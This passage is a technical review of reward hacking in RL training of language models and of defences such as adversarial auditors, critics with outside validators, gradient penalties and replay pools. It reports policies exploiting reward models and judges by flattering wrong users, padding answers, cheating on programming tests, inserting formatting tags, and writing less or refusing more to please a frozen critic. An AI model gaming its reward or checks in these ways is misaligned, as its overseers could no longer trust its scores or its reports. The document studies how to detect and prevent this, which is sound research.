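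Baldo and colleagues then tested whether they could use the discovered exploits to fix the reward model permanently. They paired high-scoring counselling replies that triggered no penalties with replies that triggered at least one, added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 examples, and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against it without penalties, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. In a run with the new reward model, Dynalize found mostly different exploits from the original ones. A single round of fresh judgments had evidently removed some exploits but left others.

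### An auditor trained against a hacker

Developers can also search for exploits before the real policy finds them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two additional models against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model that earns reward for high scores and for avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is genuine, using the reward model's internal activations instead of the text.

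An automatic rule, rather than a person, judges the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues count an answer as an exploit if it scores higher than the answer people preferred, but its activations in the reward model differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's do. The rule therefore relies partly on the reward model it is meant to correct. They acknowledge that it may miss failures that lie along the preferred direction, but in their tests it worked about as well as verifying exploits with task-specific measurements.

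They then freeze the Auditor and train the actual policy. Its reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate, so an answer that the Auditor considers exploitative earns almost nothing. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were:

| Measure (lower is better) | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained once | With Auditor |
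|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user who is wrong | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker's outputs, so the last two columns show what the Auditor added beyond that data. With the Auditor, the policy also solved slightly more programming problems than with the reward model alone (38.4% against 37.1%), but it still cheated nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

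Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen Auditor is robust because it has already faced a Hacker that tried to evade it. This argument holds only for the kinds of exploit the Hacker found. An Auditor trained on excessive agreement could also detect excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

The Auditor's accuracy is uncertain even on familiar exploits. Among high-scoring answers, it misclassified between 4.4% and 8.6% of each kind. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, but the reported AUCs are 0.79 to 0.84, so the AUCs were probably measured on a harder set of answers. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

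### Critics with an outside validator

The judges in Dynalize and Adversarial Reward Auditing give the final verdict themselves. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a learned critic chooses what to check, and an outside validator gives the verdict. For a biography, the critic picks a claim that is probably false, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. The critic earns the reward if the failure is real, the policy earns it otherwise, and both models keep learning.

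This greatly reduces the number of checks needed. When an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9% after 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% after 439,000. The validator also graded the final biographies, so we can't tell from these figures whether the policy had learned to exploit it. Programming benchmarks provide a more independent test. On these, the stronger base model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran far more tests.

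When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in the biography task, a smaller policy scored slightly lower after training than before it (60.7% versus 61.9%). Continuing to train the critic gives no protection if the verdicts it learns from are worthless.

When the critic was frozen in the programming task, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. In the biography task, the policy trained with a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of facts right (82.5%, against 81.7% with a critic that kept learning) by writing less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning and 19.6 before training. A safety policy could similarly satisfy a frozen critic by refusing more requests.

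The validator prevents the critic from penalising the policy for failures that don't exist. It does not help when the critic misses a real failure, because the policy then earns the full reward. A policy can therefore still exploit this arrangement by producing kinds of failure that the critic doesn't check for.

### Why learned monitors help only in part

Baldo and colleagues consider it hard, if not impossible, to avoid exploits while relying purely on reward models. One reason is an imbalance of information. In a Dynalize run, the policy received rewards for about 102,000 outputs, while the model looking for new exploits read about 1,280 of them. A policy can obtain as many scores as developers have the compute to produce, but a discriminator learns something new about safety only when a judge contributes knowledge that it lacks. Training the discriminator for longer, or against a stronger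 opponent, does not create that knowledge. Some new outputs will also be ambiguous, and it will be impossible to tell from existing judgments whether they are acceptable.

The imbalance matters less if each judgment applies to many outputs. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In one case, 25 judgments were enough to help a robot learn to push a mug onto a coaster. Language models can also catch blatant exploits without new human labels. Developers can save human judgments for cases where the models are uncertain, but the models may also be wrong when their confidence is high. Developers can discover those errors only by having people check some of the outputs that every automated judge has approved.

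## Do gradient penalties help?

A gradient penalty limits how sharply a discriminator's score can change between similar outputs. This makes individual examples harder to memorise and removes some of the narrow score peaks that a policy could exploit, but the penalty adds no knowledge about safety. The evidence for such penalties is strong in image GANs and mixed for learned rewards. For text, it is also unclear which outputs should count as similar.

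### Lipschitz continuity and the three main penalties

A function f is k-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs x and x′,

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le k\,\|x-x'\|$$

The slope of a differentiable k-Lipschitz function never exceeds k. In an earlier example, a discriminator scored a real image and a generated one 0.5 apart, although the images were only 0.01 apart. A 1-Lipschitz discriminator could score them at most 0.01 apart.

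The constraint became popular with the Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator can output any number, and training maximises the difference between its average scores for real and generated data. If the discriminator must be 1-Lipschitz, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. When the real data are always 0 and the generator always outputs d, this distance is |d|, so it shrinks as d approaches 0, unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

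The first Wasserstein GANs enforced the constraint by capping each of the discriminator's weights. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that this produced overly simple discriminators, and replaced the cap with a penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

Here x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one, and λ is 10. The penalty is one-centred, meaning it pulls the slope towards 1, because the best possible discriminator has a slope of 1 along lines that join matching real and generated samples. This method, WGAN-GP, is much less sensitive to network design than a standard GAN. Of 200 randomly chosen designs, 189 reached a moderate image-quality score with WGAN-GP and 42 did with a standard GAN.

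That comparison changed the loss as well as adding the penalty. However, *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) notes that the one-centred penalty also improves GANs that don't use the Wasserstein distance, so a better distance can't be the whole explanation. The constraint is also only approximate, because, as *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) points out, training controls the slope only at the points it samples.

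Zero-centred penalties pull the slope towards 0 instead. The two most common ones apply to the logit s:

$$R_1 = \frac{g}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\|\nabla s(x)\|^2\big] \qquad\qquad R_2 = \frac{g}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\|\nabla s(x)\|^2\big]$$

where g sets the strength. R1 flattens the discriminator around real data, and R2 flattens it around generated data.

### A GAN with two parameters

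Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced R1 and R2 after studying a GAN simple enough to solve by hand, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data are at 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and gives x a logit of ψx. With the ordinary GAN objective and very small steps, the two parameters change at the rates

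$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = D(\theta)\,\psi \qquad\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -D(\theta)\,\theta$$

The generator moves its output θ in the direction of the score's slope ψ, and the discriminator changes ψ to lower the score at θ. Multiplying the rate of change of θ by θ and that of ψ by ψ, then adding the products, gives zero, so θ² + ψ² stays constant. The two parameters therefore circle the equilibrium at θ = ψ = 0 without getting any closer.

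Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator develops a negative slope, which pushes the generator towards 0. When the generator gets there, its output is perfect, but ψ has reached −1, the steepest slope in the cycle, so the generator overshoots to −1. The process then repeats in reverse. If both parts update simultaneously with learning rate h, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + h²/4), so θ and ψ slowly spiral outwards.

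A zero-centred penalty adds −gψ to the discriminator's rate of change, which damps the motion. R1 and R2 are the same here, because the slope is ψ everywhere. Mescheder and colleagues show that the behaviour close to the equilibrium depends on the two eigenvalues

$$-\frac{g}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{g^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

where f′(0) depends on the loss and equals 1/2 for the ordinary GAN. A negative real part means that small deviations shrink, and an imaginary part means that the parameters rotate:

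| Strength g | Eigenvalues | Path near the equilibrium | Eventual shrinkage per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circle | 0% |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Inward spiral | 10% |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Direct | 39% |
| 5 | −0.05 and −4.95 | Direct but slow | 5% |

The best strength is 2f′(0), or 1 in this case. A much stronger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves.

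WGAN-GP does not converge on this example. Its penalty is smallest when the discriminator's slope, ψ, is 1 or −1, so the discriminator keeps a slope even when the generator is exactly right, and this slope pushes the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP still works well in practice.

They also prove that R1 and R2 make more general GANs converge. The proof requires that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any deviation, and that training starts close to the equilibrium and uses small learning rates. In their image experiments, generators trained without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of picture, while R1 kept training stable.

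The Dirac-GAN is a less reliable guide to language models. Its circling arises because the real data occupy a single point (or, in larger GANs, a thin surface). Under certain assumptions, training converges locally even without a penalty when the two distributions overlap fully, and a language model gives every text some probability. A policy also learns from the discriminator's scores, not its slope. The swings in the earlier two-output example came instead from overly large policy updates between refits.

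### Where the penalty has to apply

Convergence near the equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the discriminator generalises. Thanh-Tung and colleagues show that R1 and R2 cannot prevent memorisation by themselves. A discriminator can be flat at every training example and rise steeply between them, so the penalty is zero even though the examples are perfectly separated. The one-centred penalty limits the slope between examples, but images are usually far apart. If two images are 30 apart, a slope of 1 allows their scores to differ by 30.

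Thanh-Tung and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas and pull the slope towards 0 along the lines between real and generated samples. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with five discriminator updates per generator update, which encourages overfitting. With their penalty, the GAN produced recognisable digits after 1,000 iterations, whereas with the other penalties or none it had learned nothing after 10,000. However, a very strong penalty leaves the discriminator unable to distinguish real samples from generated ones.

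*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows that convergence proofs can also be a poor guide to early training. It uses the same pairwise loss as Generative Adversarial Distillation, but for images. It proves that this loss does not always converge without a penalty, but that adding either R1 or R2 is enough for local convergence.

In practice, training with R1 alone soon diverged on a dataset with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, at every penalty strength tested between 0.1 and 100, because the discriminator's slope exploded on generated images. Early in training, these are far from the real ones, so flattening the score around real data has little effect on the slope there. Training was stable with both R1 and R2, but the variety of the generated images still depended on the loss. The pairwise loss covered all 1,000 kinds of image, while the ordinary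 GAN loss covered 693.

Huang and colleagues' final model also beat StyleGAN2, a well-known image GAN, on a dataset of faces, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. Most of this improvement probably came from newer network designs. In their step-by-step comparison, the new loss and penalties reduced FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, while the later design changes reduced it to 7.05.

Any gradient penalty on a safety discriminator should apply to the policy's outputs as well as the reference data. The policy explores the regions around its own outputs, and an unconstrained score is most likely to be wrong there.

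### Smooth rewards in imitation learning

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies an off-policy version of adversarial imitation, which saves time by reusing stored experience from earlier policies. The method also learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each situation and action and is trained partly on its own predictions.

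Blondé and colleagues argue that overfitting spreads from the discriminator to the policy. When the discriminator memorises the demonstrations, its reward has narrow peaks around them, which create peaks in the value function that the policy then overfits to. They tested this on six simulated control tasks with at most ten demonstrations each. Without a gradient penalty, the agents collected almost no reward. Two other common remedies, spectral normalisation (rescaling the discriminator's weights to limit its slope) and softened labels, helped but left performance far below the expert's. With the penalty, the agents came close to the expert. Penalising only slopes above 1 worked about as well, so limiting the slope appears to matter more than holding it at 1.

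They also give a theoretical reason why the penalty matters, which is that even a modest slope in the reward can become a steep slope in the value function if a small change persists over many steps. If a situation stays the same forever and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, a change that raises each reward by 0.01 raises the value by 0.01 × 1/(1 − 0.99), or 1, so the value function is 100 times as steep as the reward. Blondé and colleagues' formula gives a factor of only about 7, because their proof adds the squares of the slopes where it should add the slopes themselves. Correcting this strengthens their argument for keeping the reward smooth.

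However, the penalty was not necessary in on-policy training, where the policy learns only from its latest attempts. Agents reached their peak sooner without it on two of the five tasks, though it helped on the other three, most clearly on Humanoid, the hardest. Developers who train language models with GRPO usually use fresh outputs and no learned value function, so the on-policy result is probably more relevant to them.

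Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, cast doubt on whether the penalty is needed, even in off-policy training. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices, including seven ways of regularising the discriminator. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, matching two standard methods for preventing overfitting: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

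Agents did very well without regularisation on the four easiest tasks, all of which were among those where Blondé and colleagues had found it essential. The discriminator's learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. Orsini and colleagues found that an unregularised discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which gives it less opportunity to memorise. In a revised version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make the discriminator smoother, though less directly. That is a reasonable defence of smoothness, but it means a gradient penalty is only one of several ways to achieve it.

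Regularisation mattered more when the demonstrations came from people instead of trained agents, presumably because human behaviour has more quirks to memorise. Xu and Denil's method, which treats the policy's outputs as unlabelled, did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations. Safety reference data also tend to come from people, so these two tasks may be a better guide to safety discriminators than the other eight, although two tasks are little evidence.

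### What is a small change to a text?

All these penalties rely on a distance between inputs. For images and robot positions, a small numerical change is usually a small change in meaning. For text, the distance depends on how developers turn words into numbers.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained a small language GAN on sequences of 32 characters, each represented by a list of zeros with a single 1. The same representation works for tokens. Replacing one token with any other moves the text a distance of √2, or 1.41, so changing "10 mg" to "90 mg" moves it as far as correcting a typing error. Replacing a ten-token opening phrase moves it by √20, or 4.5. Inserting one word at the start of a 500-token answer shifts every later token, which can move the text by more than 30 even though the meaning hardly changes.

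A 1-Lipschitz logit could therefore change by at most 1.41 when a single digit makes a dose lethal, but by up to 4.5 when the policy swaps one stock phrase for another. A logit of 4.5 corresponds to a score of 0.99, so the discriminator can still use the phrase as a shortcut under this constraint.

Another problem is that the points halfway between two texts aren't texts. The midpoint between "safe" and "toxic", for example, is a list of numbers with a half in two places, which a policy that outputs tokens can never produce. Penalising the slope there may still smooth the discriminator, but the effect on real texts is indirect.

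Developers could instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that a network has learned for each token. Words with related meanings often have similar embeddings, but so do some opposites. The embeddings also have to stay fixed, because training could otherwise make them 100 times larger and the next layer's weights 100 times smaller. This would make every slope 100 times smaller without changing any text's score. A penalty on score differences between paraphrases would avoid these problems, but somebody would have to judge which rewordings preserve the meaning, including whether they are still safe.

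### Penalising the policy's gradient instead

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a penalty with a similar name that works differently. R1, R2 and WGAN-GP change the discriminator by penalising the slope of its score with respect to its input. Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and penalise the slope of the policy's average reward J with respect to the policy's own parameters φ. The policy maximises

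$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where γ is the penalty's strength. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the policy would hardly affect its reward.

Their argument for why such regions should be safer has three steps. The penalty first steers training towards flat maxima. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different rewards. Finally, if the true reward changes only gradually, any such pair shows that the reward used in training is wrong about at least one of the two outputs. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's outputs are within a distance δ of each other but differ in reward by more than K. If the true reward is L-Lipschitz and K is greater than Lδ, the reward model's average loss on pairwise comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

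$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this excess is at least 0.022. The proof covers policies that choose continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it does not cover language models and is only a motivation there.

To estimate the penalty's effect, Ackermann and colleagues move the parameters slightly along the gradient and compute the gradient again. In one setting, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs. They then tested the method on Qwen 2.5 models, using win rates against reference answers for general instructions and accuracy for school mathematics:

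| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
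| Mathematics with a rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The mathematics results are the stronger evidence, because the final accuracy doesn't depend on the judge used in training. On the instruction task, the same language model supplied the preferences and graded the results. In the mathematics runs with a judge, the unpenalised policy learned to fool it with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. The gradient penalty prevented most of the damage, but the penalised policies still did worse than unpenalised ones trained with the rule-based reward, so the penalty does not replace a reliable check.

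Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient grew when the policy began to exploit the judge. In a separate experiment on summaries, the size of the gradient and the reward model's loss on the policy's latest outputs fell together. Developers could therefore use the size of the gradient as a warning sign without collecting new safety labels.

But a reward can be wrong even where its gradient is small. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover regions where the reward is flat but wrong. The penalty could even push the policy into such a region, where the small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this in their experiments, but a safety discriminator could easily have such regions. If it overrates a calm, professional tone, a harmful answer in that tone will score well in almost any wording. Razin and colleagues' bound also implies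 that the gradient vanishes when all of a policy's answers earn the same reward, so it would be zero for a policy that only repeats one successful exploit.

### Which errors smoothness can correct

Suppose a person has judged one answer, and the discriminator's score for it is wrong by at most e. If the discriminator is k-Lipschitz and the correct score is L-Lipschitz, then at a distance d from that answer the error is at most

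$$e + (k+L)\,d$$

Smoothness makes each judgment also affect the scores of similar outputs. It can remove peaks around memorised examples and stop trivial edits from producing large gains in score. In GANs, it also prevents exploding gradients and damps cycling around the equilibrium.

The bound becomes useless at large distances, and a policy can move far from any judged answer during training. Smoothness also doesn't correct a broad preference for the wrong feature. Under PARED's frozen discriminator, answers grew by roughly 900 tokens. A logit that rises by only 0.005 per token is very smooth, but it would rise by 4.5 over that length. More varied data or fresh judgments could correct such a preference. When changing a single digit makes a safe answer unsafe, L is large, and a smooth discriminator must misjudge one of the two versions.

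A gradient penalty can even make a policy more likely to produce harmful outputs to earn more task reward, a failure that can occur with a perfect discriminator. If the penalty halves all the logits, the effect is the same as halving their weight w, so a harmful output needs only half as large an advantage in task reward to become equally common. Developers who add a gradient penalty should therefore measure how much it shrinks the logits and raise w to compensate.

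## Does mixing in older outputs help?

A discriminator refit only on the policy's latest outputs can lose its training examples of failures that the policy has stopped producing. Developers can keep those examples in a replay pool, a store of earlier policy outputs that they mix into later training batches. In the few direct tests, this made training steadier and improved the results. But when the discriminator is trained on source labels, mixing in older outputs also changes the density ratio it estimates, and a pool that reaches back too far can push the policy in the wrong direction.

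### From image histories to replay buffers

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, used a GAN to make simulated pictures of eyes look like photographs, then trained another network on them to estimate where a person is looking. They warn that training a discriminator only on the latest pictures lets the generator bring back flaws that the discriminator no longer detects. They therefore took half of each batch of generated pictures from the current generator and half from a buffer of earlier pictures. After each step, new pictures replaced randomly chosen ones in the buffer, so old pictures became rarer instead of disappearing at a fixed age.

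The gaze network's average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Without the buffer, the pictures also had obvious artefacts, especially around the corners of the eyes. Training on the original computer-generated pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so adversarial training without the buffer was worse than no adversarial training.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) added replay to adversarial imitation to reduce the number of attempts a simulated robot needs. Both the discriminator and the policy learn from a buffer of situations and actions from all earlier versions of the policy. The method needed about a tenth as many interactions as earlier methods, but it also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm and added a gradient penalty, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of replay on the discriminator.

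Kostrikov and colleagues point out that their discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies, not with the current one. In principle, developers can correct this by giving each stored situation-action pair the weight

$$\frac{p_{\text{current policy}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{buffer}}(s,a)}$$

A pair that makes up 2% of the current policy's behaviour but 0.1% of the buffer would then count 20 times. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because these probabilities are hard to estimate and the weighted updates could vary widely, and they found that the method worked well without them. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) still calls the omission a fundamental problem, because without the weights imitation isn't guaranteed to succeed, especially when the buffer differs greatly from the current policy's behaviour.

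### Persistent negatives, step by step

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added a replay pool to Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's text. Each item in the pool is a complete comparison, made up of a prompt, the teacher's response and an earlier student response. One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt, and the algorithm pairs each one with the teacher's response to form fresh comparisons.
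2. The algorithm assembles a batch of 256 comparisons for the discriminator, half of them fresh and half drawn at random from the pool. At the start of training, fresh comparisons fill any places that the pool cannot.
3. The discriminator learns from this batch to score the teacher's responses above the student's.
4. The updated discriminator scores only the fresh responses, and GRPO uses these scores to update the student.
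5. The fresh comparisons enter the pool, and the oldest ones leave once it holds 4,096.

Old outputs affect the policy only through the discriminator's scores, whereas in Kostrikov and colleagues' method the policy learns from them directly. Pooled comparisons replace fresh ones instead of enlarging the batch, so the discriminator gets the same number of examples and updates as in ordinary GAD. The pool covers about 16 of the 748 steps in an adversarial phase, or 2%.

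### How the pool changes the scores

Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with the two-output example used earlier, in which the teacher produces A 80% of the time and the student produces it 20% of the time. With fresh outputs only, a perfect discriminator scores A above B by log 16, or 2.77. Now suppose that the pool contains A and B equally often. The student responses in the discriminator's batch are then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap becomes

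$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.65} = 2.01$$

A is still ahead, but the score reacts less to what may be a brief shift in the student's behaviour.

On its own, this smaller gap would barely affect the student, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. In a group with two A's and six B's, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that pooling matters only if it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores, which requires at least three different responses.

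Their example of a student that switches from fabricated claims to unhelpful refusals shows how this can happen. With some invented percentages, and leaving out the constant that all responses to a prompt share, the perfect scores are:

| Response | Teacher | Latest student | Pool | Score, fresh only | Score with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Fabrication | 5% | 1% | 45% | 1.61 | −1.53 |
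| Refusal | 5% | 49% | 5% | −2.28 | −1.69 |

Without the pool, the fabrication gets the highest score, because the student now fabricates less often than the teacher. Adding the pool gives the correct answer the highest score, but only temporarily. If the student keeps avoiding fabrications, the old comparisons leave the pool after about 16 steps, and the fabrication's score climbs back towards 1.61.

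### What the proofs guarantee

If a share ρ of the batch comes from the pool, the discriminator's expected loss is

$$L_{\text{pooled}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{fresh}} + \rho\,L_{\text{old}} \;\geq\; \rho\,L_{\text{old}}$$

because the loss on fresh comparisons is never negative. With ρ = 0.5, a discriminator with a pooled loss of 0.1 therefore has an average loss of at most 0.2 on the old comparisons. Every comparison in which the student's response scores at least as high as the teacher's adds a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, so the discriminator can get at most 29% of the old comparisons wrong.

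This bound needs no special assumptions, but it is weak. It doesn't show that training will reach a low loss. When the student closely matches the teacher, the loss is near 0.69 even for a perfect discriminator, and the bound then permits any number of mistakes on old comparisons. It also concerns an average, so if fabrications make up 1% of the pool, the discriminator could misjudge all of them and still have a low loss. Ma and colleagues also prove that old comparisons can make the loss rise more steeply as the scores move away from their best values, but only for responses those comparisons cover.

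Their claim that pooling makes the reward more accurate depends on stronger assumptions. Suppose developers could repeat the training many times with different random samples. The mean squared error (MSE) of the learned scores would be their variance across repetitions plus the square of their average error, or bias. Ma and colleagues measure both against the perfect fresh-only score and assume that fresh-only training has no bias, which gives

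$$\text{MSE}_{\text{fresh}} = V_{\text{fresh}} \qquad\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{pooled}} = V_{\text{pooled}} + b^2$$

Pooling is more accurate if it reduces the variance by more than b², the squared bias it introduces. Ma and colleagues also assume that this condition holds, so the theorem gives a condition under which pooling helps but doesn't prove that pooling meets it. They measure neither the variance reduction nor the squared bias in their experiments.

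In the example with A and B, pooling biases the gap by 0.77. If the fresh-only estimate of the gap had a standard deviation of 1, pooling would have to reduce it below 0.64 to be worthwhile. If the fresh-only standard deviation were below 0.77, no reduction would be enough. The assumption that fresh-only training is unbiased is also doubtful, because a discriminator that has memorised examples or lags behind the policy can be wrong on average. By this measure, the fabrication's lower score in the table also counts as bias, although keeping that score low is the main reason to have a pool.

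### Gains over fresh-only training

The case for persistent negatives therefore depends on the experiments. Ma and colleagues trained two students on GPT-5-Chat's answers, with three training runs per student and method. Three other language models then rated the students' answers to four sets of prompts against reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. The averages over the four sets were:

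| Student | Judge | Supervised only | GAD, fresh only | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

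The pool raised these averages by 1.0 to 2.0 points. For the Qwen student, that is at least as large as ordinary GAD's gain over supervised training. The pool also gave higher scores in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these combinations share prompts and reference answers, so the results are far from independent.

The discriminator also became steadier. Its accuracy on fresh answers dropped below chance six times in the run of ordinary GAD that Ma and colleagues monitored, but only once in a run with the pool. The standard deviation of its accuracy was also lower with the pool (0.068 instead of 0.087), while the average was about the same (90.3% instead of 89.4%). Each discriminator was paired with a different student, so a student that changed more smoothly could also explain the difference.

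The final versions of both discriminators scored the same answers to 128 new prompts. Their rankings of the answers to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80. The pool had evidently changed which answers earned the most reward, but this doesn't prove that the change caused the better ratings.

Cai and colleagues train a critic, a language model that tries to identify the expert's answer, and draw half of its training comparisons from a store of all past policy answers. They added the store after observing that the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic. On mathematics problems, where answers can be checked, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the store and 35.4% without it. Supervised training alone scored 35.7%. Removing the store lowered accuracy more than removing any of the other four components they tested. The same model acts as both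 policy and critic, so the old answers may also have improved the policy directly. In poetry writing, the rewards of policy and critic still oscillated with the store.

All these experiments measured imitation or quality. None tested whether a policy returns to harmful behaviour it had abandoned, and preventing this is the main reason to use replay in safety training.

### When old outputs mislead the discriminator

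Suppose the policy in the two-output example has overshot to 99% A, while the pool still contains A and B equally often. A perfect discriminator refit on fresh outputs scores A 3.21 below B, which pushes the policy back towards the reference. If half of the policy outputs in the batch come from the pool instead, 74.5% of them are A, below the reference's 80%. The discriminator therefore scores A 0.31 above B and pushes the policy further from the reference.

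The error lasts until newer outputs fill enough of the pool. If the policy stays at 99%, a pool covering 16 steps gives the right direction again after four steps. A pool that keeps every output and already holds 400 steps of evenly split outputs takes 116 steps. Keeping outputs longer protects against the return of older failures but delays the correction of new ones.

New exploits are under-represented for the same reason. Suppose an exploit suddenly makes up 4% of the policy's outputs and the pool contains no examples of it. With a pool share of one half, the exploit makes up only 2% of the policy outputs in the discriminator's batch, so its perfect logit is log 2, or 0.69, higher than it would be without the pool. In general, a pool share of ρ can raise a logit by at most log(1/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.30 for a share of nine tenths.

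A real discriminator also gets fewer examples of the exploit to learn from. If 1% of fresh outputs contain it, a batch with 256 fresh outputs has a 92% chance of including at least one example, while a batch with 128 has a 72% chance.

Replay doesn't help much with failures that were always rare. If the policy produces a failure once in 10,000 outputs, a pool of 4,096 has a 66% chance of containing no example of it. Ma and colleagues also explored sampling comparisons more often if they were difficult for the discriminator when they entered the pool. This could give rare failures more weight once they are in the pool, but the main results come from uniform sampling.

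### Replay with labels based on answers

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) infer a reward from an expert's behaviour and combine replay with two other ways of stabilising training. They keep one buffer of positive examples and another of negative ones, covering the 50 most recent batches. They update the discriminator three times for each policy update so that it keeps up with the policy. They also clip each token's reward, which is the discriminator's logit, between −β and β so that one extreme score can't dominate an update.

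They label a solution written by the policy as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's and negative otherwise, so the labels don't depend only on the source. They also add expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negatives. Labeling by correctness makes replay less risky, because a wrong answer stays wrong however rarely the policy now produces it. Safety labels have the same advantage, as do the pooled preferences in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

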